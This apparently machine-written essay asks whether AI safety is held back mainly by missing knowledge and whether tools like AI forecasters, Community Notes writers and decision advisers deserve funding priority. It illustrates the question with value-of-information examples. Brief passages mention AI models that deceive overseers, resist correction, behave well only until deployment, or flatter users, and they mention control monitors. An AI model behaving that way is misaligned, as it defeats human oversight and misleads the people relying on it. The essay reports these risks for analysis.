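# Which obstacles to AI safety are problems of knowledge, and whether tools for better reasoning deserve priority

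## AI risk, the work meant to reduce it, and the tools in question

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Money and trained people are limited, so those in the field often argue about which work should get them. One of these arguments is about epistemic tools, which are systems that help people form accurate beliefs or judge what to trust. Examples include an AI that forecasts elections and one that checks the claims in a news story.

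### How AI could go badly wrong

People who worry about AI catastrophe mostly have one of four things in mind, or some mixture of them.

The best known risk is misalignment. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until a model's output scores well on tests and with human graders. A model can score well without pursuing what its developers intended, just as a student can pass an exam without learning the subject. If such a model is also more capable than the people overseeing it, it might deceive them, resist correction or seize resources for its own ends.

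Misuse happens when an AI does what its user asks and the user wants to hurt people, so it requires no fault in the AI. The standard example is an engineered pandemic, in which a model gives a malicious amateur help that would otherwise have to come from a trained virologist.

Another risk is a race to build more capable AI. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) may want six more months of testing but fear that a rival will overtake it in that time. Governments can fear the same about each other. Racing does harm indirectly, by making the other disasters more likely, because hurried companies test less and take fewer precautions.

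The last worry is concentration of power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that check, even if the systems worked exactly as intended. The person giving the orders could be in a government or a company.

### What safety work consists of

Alignment research, the technical part of this work, aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Some researchers work on training methods. Others work on interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal numbers what it is computing and why. A related field, AI control, assumes that a model may be misaligned and uses monitors and restrictions to keep it from doing much damage.

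Risk evaluation means finding out how dangerous a given system is. Testers might check whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. The tests don't make the model safer, so someone still has to act on an alarming result.

Company policy is one place where that can happen. Frontier developers publish rules committing them to certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they can also rewrite those rules. Laws remove that discretion, at least within the borders of the country that passes them, and international agreements would extend limits to several countries. Such an agreement needs verification, which is checking that each party is keeping it, and some response to a party that isn't.

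### Four kinds of epistemic tool, and what they can do now

AI for epistemics is the programme of building epistemic tools with AI and of making AI systems themselves reason more truthfully. Many of its concrete proposals come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes epistemic applications from those that help groups coordinate and those aimed at one particular risk, such as software that automates alignment research. These categories overlap. For instance, Forethought counts treaty verification as a coordination tool, though a verifier supplies information. A later Forethought series, introduced by *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes around twenty possible products, several of which have no finished version.

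The tools differ a lot in how far along they are. Forecasting is the furthest.

#### Forecasting

An AI forecaster takes a question about the future, such as whether a government will fall by June, and returns a probability, such as 12%. In the system built by the company Cassi AI, language models first break the question into smaller ones, write search queries, fetch recent material and discard whatever is outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

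That description comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Software generates some of the questions from data series such as share prices, and the others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which call for more judgement about one-off events.

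"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the institute could not detect a gap, which is weaker than showing that there is none. A bigger weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment criticized the parity claim for this reason in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a stake in human forecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats.

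Contests with current human entrants avoid that problem. The forecasting website Metaculus sets the same questions to bots and to professional forecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest scores on 1 December. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points a question. Individual professionals still look a little better than individual bots, since people took the top four places in the combined ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in late August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had written that language models could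 not compete with the best human forecasters.

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best humans. They are also far cheaper. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He lists conditional forecasting as an unsettled problem. Policymakers often want this kind of forecast because it predicts what will happen if they pass a law. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

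Even a good conditional forecast may not distinguish cause from correlation. A weak economy can put a party into office and then persist, so the party's victory predicts a weak economy without causing it. History runs only once, which makes causal forecasts very hard to score. To get around this, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

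Human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. This matters for people working on AI safety, who mainly want forecasts about AI. In the summer of 2026, both groups of forecasters put a 5% chance on AI solving a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics) that year, and AI solved one.

#### Fact-checking and context notes

Community Notes already runs at scale on the social network X. Volunteers propose short, sourced notes to go with misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives the highest scores to notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Once a note's score passes a threshold, everyone who sees the post sees the note.

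Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes too, while people still do the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these AI writers, which they built as members of X's Community Notes team. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes shown to the public. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it proposed its note first 60% of the time. The public now sees 86% more notes per day, counting those from both people and AI, than before X allowed AI writers.

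In an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes roughly 0.1 higher than the human ones. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.01, so "preferred across the spectrum" is true but overstates the preference on the right. A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, against 18% of the human ones). Li and Bakker caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the AI notes were worse, because X made AI writers wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

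Ratings are scarce. A note effectively needs ten of them to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes stuck without a verdict had fewer. On partisan subjects, more ratings may not help. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that when influencers claimed officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral race, people and AI systems both submitted corrections, but none cleared the rating process. Her own bot also had trouble gathering information before the rating stage, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published.

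Community Notes left 93.1% of false claims about the US midterms unflagged, according to a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources (The Straits Times, 2026, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*). AI can now write a decent note quickly, but that doesn't ensure that political opponents will approve it.

#### Argument analysis

A text can mislead without containing a false statement, and argument analysers are meant to catch this. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) gives the example of rhetoric highlighting, a web page overlay that underlines sentences which persuade by unfair means. The software would split an article into its explicit and implied claims and fetch the relevant passages from any work the article cites. It would then run classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular faults such as selective quotation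 or loaded language, estimate how much each fault matters, and show the reader only the important ones. A more modest version is a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it.

In December 2025 Forethought judged that early versions of the assessment software existed but nobody had yet built them into a smooth reading experience. Cost was one obstacle, since checking an hour's reading with five language model calls per sentence would have cost at least a dollar at the prices of the time, and perhaps hundreds of dollars with the most expensive models. That would be absurd for one person browsing the news but trivial for a government report with thousands of readers. The quality of these assessments is also harder to measure than that of forecasts, which can be checked once the question resolves, because careful readers can go on disagreeing about whether a sentence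 misleads.

#### Advisers to decision-makers

Forethought's "automated deep briefings" would gather the relevant facts for a person facing a decision, as an executive assistant might. A minister weighing export controls on computer chips might get a summary of who makes the chips, what earlier controls achieved and which of those findings experts dispute.

A more ambitious adviser would simulate the consequences of a proposed action. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness include a scenario planner that does this. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the system identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions step by step, while a "game master" model determines what each decision leads to. The system runs the simulation hundreds of times and reports which outcomes were common and which factors led to one outcome rather than another.

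Forethought thinks a basic version of the AI adviser is well within reach of current models. This seems right, since they can easily write plausible narratives, but it is much less clear whether anyone should believe them. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the game master would affect every simulation. Tests on past events would help somewhat. The AI adviser is well behind the forecaster for now because, although it can be built, nobody can yet vouch for its reliability.

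### Who disagrees about what

Forethought wants many more people in AI safety to work on tools like these. The Future of Life Foundation has a programme on AI for human reasoning, which its researcher Oly Sourbut discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Other backers include 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good, and Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, though it has since closed its Forecasting Fund. Their critics don't think a lack of knowledge is the problem. Some say the hard part is technical, because nobody knows how to align a system more capable than its makers. Others point to the incentives of competing developers, or say that nobody has the power to enforce limits on those developers. The disagreement is about priority, since a critic can think accurate forecasts are well worth having and still want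 the next million dollars to go elsewhere.

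## What it means for an obstacle to be a problem of knowledge

To call knowledge the bottleneck in AI safety is to claim that giving the people who make decisions about AI the knowledge they lack would achieve more than giving them better incentives, more authority or a working alignment technique. This goes further than saying that they lack a good deal of knowledge, which everyone agrees on. Development economists have a similar debate about why poor countries stay poor, and their terms are useful here.

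### Binding constraints

A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the factor whose improvement would raise the chance of success most, while improving other factors would do little. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses this idea to set economic priorities, and objects to giving governments a long list of reforms. In its model, an economy has many distortions, each a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people doing it. Narrowing one gap brings a direct gain but also has good or bad side effects on the others. For example, cutting the tariff on parts can leave a country worse off if another tariff already draws too much investment into the finished goods. Nobody can work out all these side effects in advance, so the paper recommends choosing the reform with the largest direct gain.

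Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how one might find it. Both countries saved little. In Brazil, the overnight interest rate after inflation was over 30% in 1998, and the country had borrowed about as much as it could from abroad. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, investment at home did not rise. More savings would therefore have done little for El Salvador's growth.

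Scarcity alone, then, doesn't make something a bottleneck. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* (MCC is the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency) uses four signs:

- The missing thing has a high price.
- Growth tends to move when the supply of it changes.
- People take on costs or risks to get round the shortage.
- Businesses that need little of it thrive while those that need a lot do badly, as camels do better than hippos where there is no water.

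If ignorance were the constraint on AI safety, we would expect decision-makers to pay well for good information and change their plans when they got it. We would also expect them to work around missing information, for example by imposing wide safety margins that a better-informed regulator could narrow.

Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, collects several objections to the method, including Rodriguez's question of why a government must remove one constraint entirely rather than halve two. Aghion and Durlauf noted that the method can't handle a factor that lacks both supply and demand. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complains that it seldom yields priorities in practice, because analysts can show almost any problem to be a major constraint in some context. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, concedes that one can never be sure of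 having found the right constraint. But he replies that anyone who recommends a remedy presumes that some constraint binds, and others can ask which one and on what evidence. We can fairly ask both sides in the dispute over epistemic tools the same questions.

The main bottleneck can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues take the crash as a sign that weak institutions, which had mattered less before, can become the binding constraint as an economy grows. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a similar shift in its own field. Two years earlier, the quality of the underlying AI models was the main limit on epistemic tools. Now many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the effort put into building them matters more.

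#### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful. Education, for example, needs complements. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without raising incomes as people had hoped. Thailand in 2005 had only reached the level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, yet Thailand's income had boomed while Ghana's stagnated. Skilled workers need employers, roads and credit before their skills can raise their incomes. Santos and Hani add that much of the schooling taught very little. In six of ten countries studied, at least half the young adults who had finished primary school couldn't read a few sentences without help. Information can also fail in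 these two ways, since a report may reach someone who can't act on it or someone who learns nothing from it.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analyzes the relation between information and action for a firm that evaluates an AI agent and repairs the faults it finds. Even perfect evaluation is worthless if the firm can't repair anything. It is also worthless if the firm can repair everything for free, since it would then fix every part regardless. Evaluation is useful between these extremes. For example, a firm that can repair only one of two suspect parts gains from knowing which is worse. Whether evaluation and repair are complements or substitutes therefore depends on how much repair the firm can do.

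Zhang and Esposito suggest checking whether findings wait for someone to act on them. If they do, repair is scarcer than information, and if the firm acts on each finding as it arrives, information is scarcer. They studied a firm whose AI interviews job applicants. From March to August 2026, its reviewers scored a batch of interviews about every two weeks, but the firm changed the live system's behaviour only three times. This looks more like a shortage of repair than of information, though one update could have dealt with many findings.

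### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, which won a decision analysis prize in 2025, traces ways of measuring it back to Schlaifer's work in 1959. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the measure is a subtraction:

value of information = expected payoff when choosing after learning − expected payoff when choosing now

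In symbols, let *a* be the action, *θ* the unknown fact, *s* the finding and *u* the payoff:

V = E_s[ max_a E( u(a, θ) | s ) ] − max_a E[ u(a, θ) ]

The first term is the average payoff of someone who picks the best action for each finding, and the second is the payoff of someone who must pick one action for all cases. V can't be negative for someone who decides alone and understands the finding, because they can always ignore it. Information can hurt when several parties react to each other. V is zero if no possible finding would change the choice.

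Suppose a developer has a model with a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it earns 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, and holding it back earns 0. A perfect test would reveal whether the model is safe.

A liable developer, one that bears all the harm it causes, has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from releasing an untested model, so it doesn't release and gets 0. With the test, it can release in the 80% of cases where the model is safe, which raises its average payoff from 0 to 8, so the test is worth 8 to the developer.

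A shielded developer bears only a tenth of the harm, so it loses 10 from an unsafe release. Releasing untested is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to it, so it releases. The test would let it avoid the unsafe release and raise its expected payoff to 8, a gain of only 2. Society bears the full harm, so the test would raise its expected payoff from −12 to 8, a gain of 20. The developer would therefore refuse to pay 3 for the test, even though it is worth 20 to society.

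A racing developer also bears a tenth of the harm, but it loses 15 by waiting, perhaps because a rival would take its customers. It loses only 10 by releasing a model it knows is unsafe, so it releases whatever the test result, and the test has no value.

| Developer | Choice without the test | Choice after a bad result | Worth of the test to the developer | Worth of the test to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
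| Liable (bears all the harm) | Hold back | Hold back | 8 | 8 |
| Shielded (bears a tenth) | Release | Hold back | 2 | 20 |
| Racing (bears a tenth, loses 15 by waiting) | Release | Release | 0 | 0 |

The test does society more good when the shielded developer has it than when the liable one does, because the liable developer was already being careful. So information can be useful even when developers have bad incentives, unless those incentives are so strong that developers would make the same choice whatever they learned. The example also shows that the price of information is a poor measure of its worth in this field, since a shielded developer pays little for tests even where they would do the most good.

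For the shielded developer, liability and testing are substitutes. Making the developer liable for all the harm would lead it to hold back, which would gain society 12. The test alone gains society 20, and adding liability to it gains nothing more.

For the racing developer, the test and full liability are complements. If the law makes the developer bear all the harm but it has no test, it releases, because its expected loss of 12 is still smaller than the 15 it would lose by holding back. It also releases if it has the test without the liability. With both, it holds back after a bad result, because releasing would then lose it 100. Society gains 20, if the 15 is business that passes to a rival rather than a loss to everyone. Neither measure changes the developer's decision without the other, so it makes little sense to ask which one is the binding constraint.

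A test is also worth more to someone who is undecided. The liable developer is indifferent between releasing and holding back when the chance of an unsafe model is 1 in 11, about 9%, and the test is then worth about 9.1. The test would be worth only 1 if the chance were 1%, when the developer would release without it, or 90%, when the developer would hold back without it. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a more general result of this kind, which holds when the whole range of possible payoffs shifts up or down. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the practical advice that people building an AI evaluation should first specify which decisions depend on it.

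#### Imperfect tests

Real tests miss some unsafe models. Suppose a test catches half of them and never flags a safe one. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to about 11%. That is still above the liable developer's 9% threshold, so this developer holds the model back whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to it. The same test is worth 1 to the shielded developer, and 10 to society when that developer uses it.

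An AI system that notices when someone is testing it creates a worse problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy another. In a well-designed test, the AI can't tell testing from deployment, because an AI that can may behave well until it is deployed. If safe and unsafe models all pass, passing is no evidence of safety, and a liable developer who understood this would still not release the model. A developer who trusted the test would release it and get −12 on average instead of 0. Information can hurt a lone decision-maker only if they misjudge how reliable it is.

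### Five kinds of ignorance and three other lacks

An epistemic bottleneck is a binding constraint that would loosen if decision-makers had more accurate beliefs but the same aims and powers. The definition holds aims and powers fixed because changing them can also loosen a constraint, without correcting anyone's beliefs. For example, a developer racing a rival would hold back an unsafe model if it cared more about the public or could stop the rival.

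There are at least five things that a decision-maker may fail to know.

- **Facts about a system.** The developers in the example don't know whether their model is unsafe. Risk evaluation is meant to tell them.
- **What is coming.** A government may need three years to set up an inspectorate, and would like to know whether dangerous models will arrive in two years or ten. This is a job for forecasters, if they stop underestimating AI progress.
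- **What others believe.** The heads of two companies might each think the race reckless and assume that the other doesn't. Each could know everything about the models and still get this wrong.
- **What others are doing.** A rival that promised to pause may be training a larger model in secret. Verification addresses this kind of ignorance, and it may take inspectors or measurements of power use as well as clever analysis.
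- **What is worth wanting.** People can be unsure how much future generations matter, or whether an AI system could have interests of its own.

A definition that holds aims fixed does not easily cover uncertainty about what is worth wanting. The best way to handle this uncertainty is to separate a person's deeper aims from their current view of what those aims require. An official who wants to treat everyone fairly might come to think, after reflection, that fairness extends to people not yet born. The official would then have the same deeper aim but understand it better. If an argument works only by replacing that aim with a different one, it would be misleading to say that it reduced the official's ignorance. The two cases will often be hard to tell apart in practice.

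Three other lacks can look like ignorance from the outside, since the result is also a bad decision or none.

One obstacle is the lack of a method. A developer may know that its model deceives testers but have no way to train the deception out.

Another obstacle is the lack of a motive. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that developers competing for market share may have limited incentives to invest in reducing risks. The racing developer is an extreme case because it knows its model is unsafe and releases it anyway.

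The last is a lack of power to act. A regulator may know that a model is dangerous and want it withdrawn, but have no authority over the company, which may be in another country.

To test whether an obstacle is a problem of knowledge, one can imagine giving the decision-maker a true and believable answer. If the decision would improve, the decision-maker was ignorant of something that mattered. If the reply would be "we know", "we don't care" or "we can't do anything about it", the obstacle is something other than ignorance.

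Often more than one thing is missing. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *AI for epistemics* describes good epistemic outcomes as roughly the product of how hard people try to understand and how able they are to do so. If either factor is zero, so is the product, which is why a better fact-checker doesn't help someone who isn't trying to find out. The comment adds that the two factors affect each other. This seems right, because people are more willing to check a claim when checking takes ten seconds than when it takes an afternoon.

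### Hard cases

#### Alignment research

The lack of an alignment technique could also be called ignorance, since alignment research produces knowledge. But knowledge of a new technique gives people a new option, rather than helping them choose among existing ones. The formula for the value of information doesn't account for new options because it assumes a fixed list of actions.

Suppose researchers find a treatment that makes any unsafe model safe at a cost of 3. A liable developer with the treatment but no test can treat every model and earn 7. With only the test, it earns 8, as before. With both, it treats only the unsafe models and earns 9.4 on average. The treatment and the test both come from research, and here they are partial substitutes. But no finding about the developer's model, however accurate, would have given it the treatment.

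By this standard, some of what people call alignment research addresses problems of knowledge, such as whether a model is deceptive, whether a treatment worked, and which of ten research directions deserves the next grant. Inventing the treatment is not a problem of knowledge.

The distinction between reasoning tools and alignment research becomes less clear if the tools become very good. A forecaster that could reliably predict whether a proposed training method would work could go through thousands of proposals until it found one that did. The forecaster would then be doing alignment research, so it would make sense to compare it with other ways of automating that research. Its success would be little evidence for the value of fact-checkers or briefings for ministers.

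#### Ignorance that pays

Some people avoid facts that would oblige them to behave better, which leaves them an excuse that behavioural economists call "moral wiggle room". *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) puts AI models in a position much like the release example. A model earns points for a successful deployment, loses points for a failed one and scores zero for a delay, and it may ask for a safety report before deciding. A person who turned down such a report could later plead ignorance.

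A company can have a financial reason to avoid finding out. Suppose a court makes a developer pay for all the harm if it knew that its model was unsafe, and for only a tenth if it didn't. A racing developer that releases untested still has an expected payoff of 6. If it takes the test and gets a bad result, it must hold back and lose 15, because releasing a model it knows is unsafe would cost 100. Its expected payoff with the test is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so the test is worth −1 to it, and it would pay to avoid taking it. This doesn't contradict the rule about lone deciders, since the court is reacting to what the developer knows.

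This obstacle is partly a problem of knowledge. If the developer learned the truth, it would hold the unsafe model back, and society would be better off. But it has a motive to stay ignorant, so offering it a better test achieves nothing. Someone would have to impose the test or remove the reward for ignorance. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points towards removing the reward when it argues that developers have a duty to test extensively before deployment to avoid negligence. If the court treated releasing an untested model as harshly as knowingly releasing an unsafe one, releasing without testing would be worth −12 to the developer, and the test would be worth 17.

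#### A fact that a company withholds

A company may know that its model is dangerous while the public doesn't. Whether this is a problem of knowledge depends on who is deciding. If the company plans to release the model anyway, more information won't change its mind. But if a regulator has the power to block the release and would do so if it knew of the danger, its only obstacle is not knowing.

Even so, most epistemic tools would be a poor remedy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses an outside review of a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. It concludes that external review is only as useful as the information and access the developer provides. An AI adviser that works from public documents would have the same limit. It might notice inconsistencies in a company's statements,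 which could be very useful to a regulator choosing which company to inspect. But getting the undisclosed facts takes a disclosure rule, an inspector with a right of entry or an employee willing to talk. The regulator does lack knowledge, but getting it may require power that the regulator doesn't have.

### When all research counts as epistemic

Some proponents use "epistemic" more broadly. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) counts how people find new facts and do new research among society's epistemic processes, along with forecasting and the spread of information. That usage is sensible for describing what advanced AI could change, but it is too broad for setting priorities, because it makes nearly any obstacle that more thinking could remove an epistemic one. A critic who says that alignment is an unsolved technical problem would be agreeing that the bottleneck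 is epistemic, and a grant for a new training method would count as spending on epistemics.

The broad sense also makes the claim very hard to refute. Economists had the same trouble with finance, which nearly every business needs. Hausmann and Tapia report that, after more than a decade of growth diagnostics, analysts often found it harder to rule out finance as the constraint than to argue that it was, and that finance often got more attention than it deserved. Knowledge is needed even more widely than finance. Every failure in AI safety involves somebody who didn't know something, so an advocate can always find some missing knowledge to point to.

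An argument can go wrong if "problem of knowledge" changes meaning partway through. AI safety is held up by things nobody knows, if these include how to align a system more capable than its makers. But forecasters and fact-checkers may not supply that kind of knowledge, so it doesn't follow that they deserve the next million dollars. Anyone arguing for a particular tool has to name a decision-maker, a belief the tool would correct, and a choice that would change as a result.

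## The argument that epistemic tools are a high-leverage safety investment

Supporters of epistemic tools rarely set out their case step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Almost nobody wants a catastrophe, so if AI causes one, it will come through error or failed coordination.
2. AI can greatly improve human judgement, and it can do so in time.
3. Targeted work can bring the tools forward by months, and months can matter.
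4. The market will provide too few of them.
5. People can build them without anyone's consent, whereas slowing AI down takes agreement.

The conclusion is that more of the people and money in AI safety should go to these tools. This conclusion depends on all five premises, or something close to them. For example, if companies were going to build the tools next year anyway, funding that work could be a poor use of a donor's money even if the tools were extremely valuable.

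### Premise 1: catastrophe would come through error or failed coordination

Raymond Douglas's forum post *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* starts from the observation that basically nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, he reasons, they must have been too bad at working out what was true, steering their institutions or solving collective action problems, in which individually sensible choices lead to a result nobody wants. He infers that a society good enough at all three could largely eliminate the risks it creates for itself. It could also avoid the alignment problem for as long as necessary, perhaps because its leaders followed advice from AI systems to pause.

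In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden says he thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", since the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. He estimates that his own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

This estimate is one person's judgement, and it gives an upper limit on what better tools could achieve. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks it would be 8% if everyone who mattered had calibrated beliefs. Tools that moved people a tenth of the way to calibrated beliefs would lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, if the effect is proportional. As with other conditional forecasts, the estimate also includes the effects of other things that would be different in that world. A world whose leaders judge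 AI risk well probably also has better institutions, which would reduce the risk by themselves, so some of the estimated reduction comes from things that advisers and fact-checkers don't provide.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* supports the argument by pointing out that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19 and rushed into wars that all sides later regretted. The climate example fits the argument poorly, because the scientists had already supplied the knowledge. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people sometimes know about a problem and still fail to act or coordinate.

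The main objection is that someone can help bring about a catastrophe without wanting one and without being mistaken, as the racing developer in the earlier example does. Douglas's own list of challenges also includes people who would accept a substantial risk of misalignment if it brought medical advances soon enough to save them or their families. Better information might change a few of their minds, but the rest have different priorities.

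A commenter on Douglas's post raised a different objection, that the label "general epistemics" understates the importance of understanding crucial facts in time. The commenter argued that disaster might come because nobody understood such a fact early enough, or because the few who did couldn't get others to listen. Douglas agreed that he was leaving a lot out and that "epistemics" was a big stretch as a name for the whole category.

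The rest of the argument can still proceed from a weaker premise, that a good share of the risk comes from mistakes. This seems quite likely. But the case for priority then depends on how large that share is, and Finnveden's guess is the only figure available.

### Premise 2: AI can greatly improve judgement in time

Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), also by Finnveden, gives several reasons to expect a large improvement. AI makes careful investigation easier, so people could assemble overwhelming evidence on questions that now take too much work to settle. Researchers can also control an AI's training data. They could train a model only on text from before 2020, ask it about 2021 and see which ways of reasoning get the answers right, which they can't do with a person who lived through 2021. Finally, people might come to trust an AI's honesty more than they can trust a human expert's.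 Finnveden adds that in some cases this last benefit requires significant progress on alignment, so the case for the tools depends partly on technical work that competes with them for funding.

#### Fast takeoff

"In time" is the hard part of this premise. Finnveden himself finds it unclear whether AI will by default become good at analysing these problems before or after it becomes able to cause them. The worry is greatest for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, because institutions would then have no time to adopt a new adviser, let alone learn when to rely on it.

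Douglas accepts that his approach fails if takeoff is really fast. He thinks it could work at the pace he saw when he wrote, for these reasons:

- People get much less out of existing models than they could, so some of the gains don't have to wait for better ones.
- Beyond some tipping point, society would be capable enough to see that it should invest in becoming more capable.
- Tools that everybody needs could probably run on modest models. He thought that Claude 4, an Anthropic model that is now well out of date, might be good enough.
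- Tools that need much stronger models, such as aids to international negotiation or to the oversight of AI companies, need relatively few users.

The last two points are the most useful, because they separate building a very good tool from getting millions of people to use it. The tipping point is more speculative. One commenter doubted that any level of competence would end the danger for good, and Douglas agreed that the realistic goal is a society that keeps solving new problems.

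Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed to applicants in February 2026, said that frontier models might match superforecasters before 2030. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer detect a gap between the two on its own test. So at least one kind of epistemic tool, AI forecasting, arrived early. But overall AI progress has also been faster than forecast, so the dangers may arrive early too.

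#### The internet comparison

People once had similar hopes for the internet. A commenter on Douglas's post wrote that someone who heard in 1980 about both the internet and Claude 4 would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions. In practice it made matters both better and worse. The commenter suggested that people who try to push AI towards good uses should expect about as much effect as internet activists had.

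Another commenter, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative. In the commenter's view, this changed for the worse some time after Facebook launched, when companies began to measure engagement and learned that anger increases it. Language models had already begun to lie, cheat and flatter their users, and the commenter expected commercial and military demand to make this worse.

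Douglas agrees that current models will by default make things both better and worse, but lists some ways AI differs from the internet. The problems are more pressing, which may motivate people to use the tools well. The average head of a frontier developer is somewhat worried about causing extinction, whereas the head of a social media company may be comfortable with a product that harms the world overall. Few people control AI now, so it may be easier to steer. Much of the benefit comes from making powerful decision-makers better informed, a narrower task than improving the conversation of a billion people.

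The best of these replies is that the task is narrower. A government could pay for a briefing tool for a few hundred officials without selling their attention to advertisers, so the pressure that spoiled social media would be weaker. The reply is much less convincing for fact-checkers and other tools for the general public, which reach people through the same commercial platforms. The worried executives have kept building more capable systems, so their worry can't be relied on to restrain them.

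Another criticism in the same discussion was that supporters have settled on AI too early. Community Notes, perhaps the most successful recent tool of this kind, began without language models. Douglas agreed that the programme should probably include many things that aren't language models.

### Premise 3: months of progress matter

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. They think extra work might speed up the most commercially attractive applications by a few weeks or months, and those that are less profitable or harder to envision by many months or even years.

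They care about such small amounts because AI capabilities are changing quickly. A tool that keeps up with the best models may be far more useful than one that is six months behind. A small speed-up could also change which of two capabilities comes first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of verification tools that arrive a few months earlier and let governments agree on safety commitments before anyone develops dangerous systems.

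A toy calculation shows how much this could be worth. Let *G* be the number of months by which a protective tool arrives after the danger it is meant for (negative if it arrives before). Bringing the tool forward by *m* months changes the order only if *G* lies between 0 and *m*:

chance of changing the order = P(0 < G < m)

If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it, a three-month speed-up has a 3/48, or about 6%, chance of making it arrive before the danger instead of after. For a one-year speed-up, the chance is 25%. A 6% chance of having an important safeguard ready in time could easily justify a modest project, and even when the order stays the same, people get three more months of use. But these benefits begin only when decision-makers start to rely on the tool, so finishing a prototype early gains nothing if it then sits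 unused for a year.

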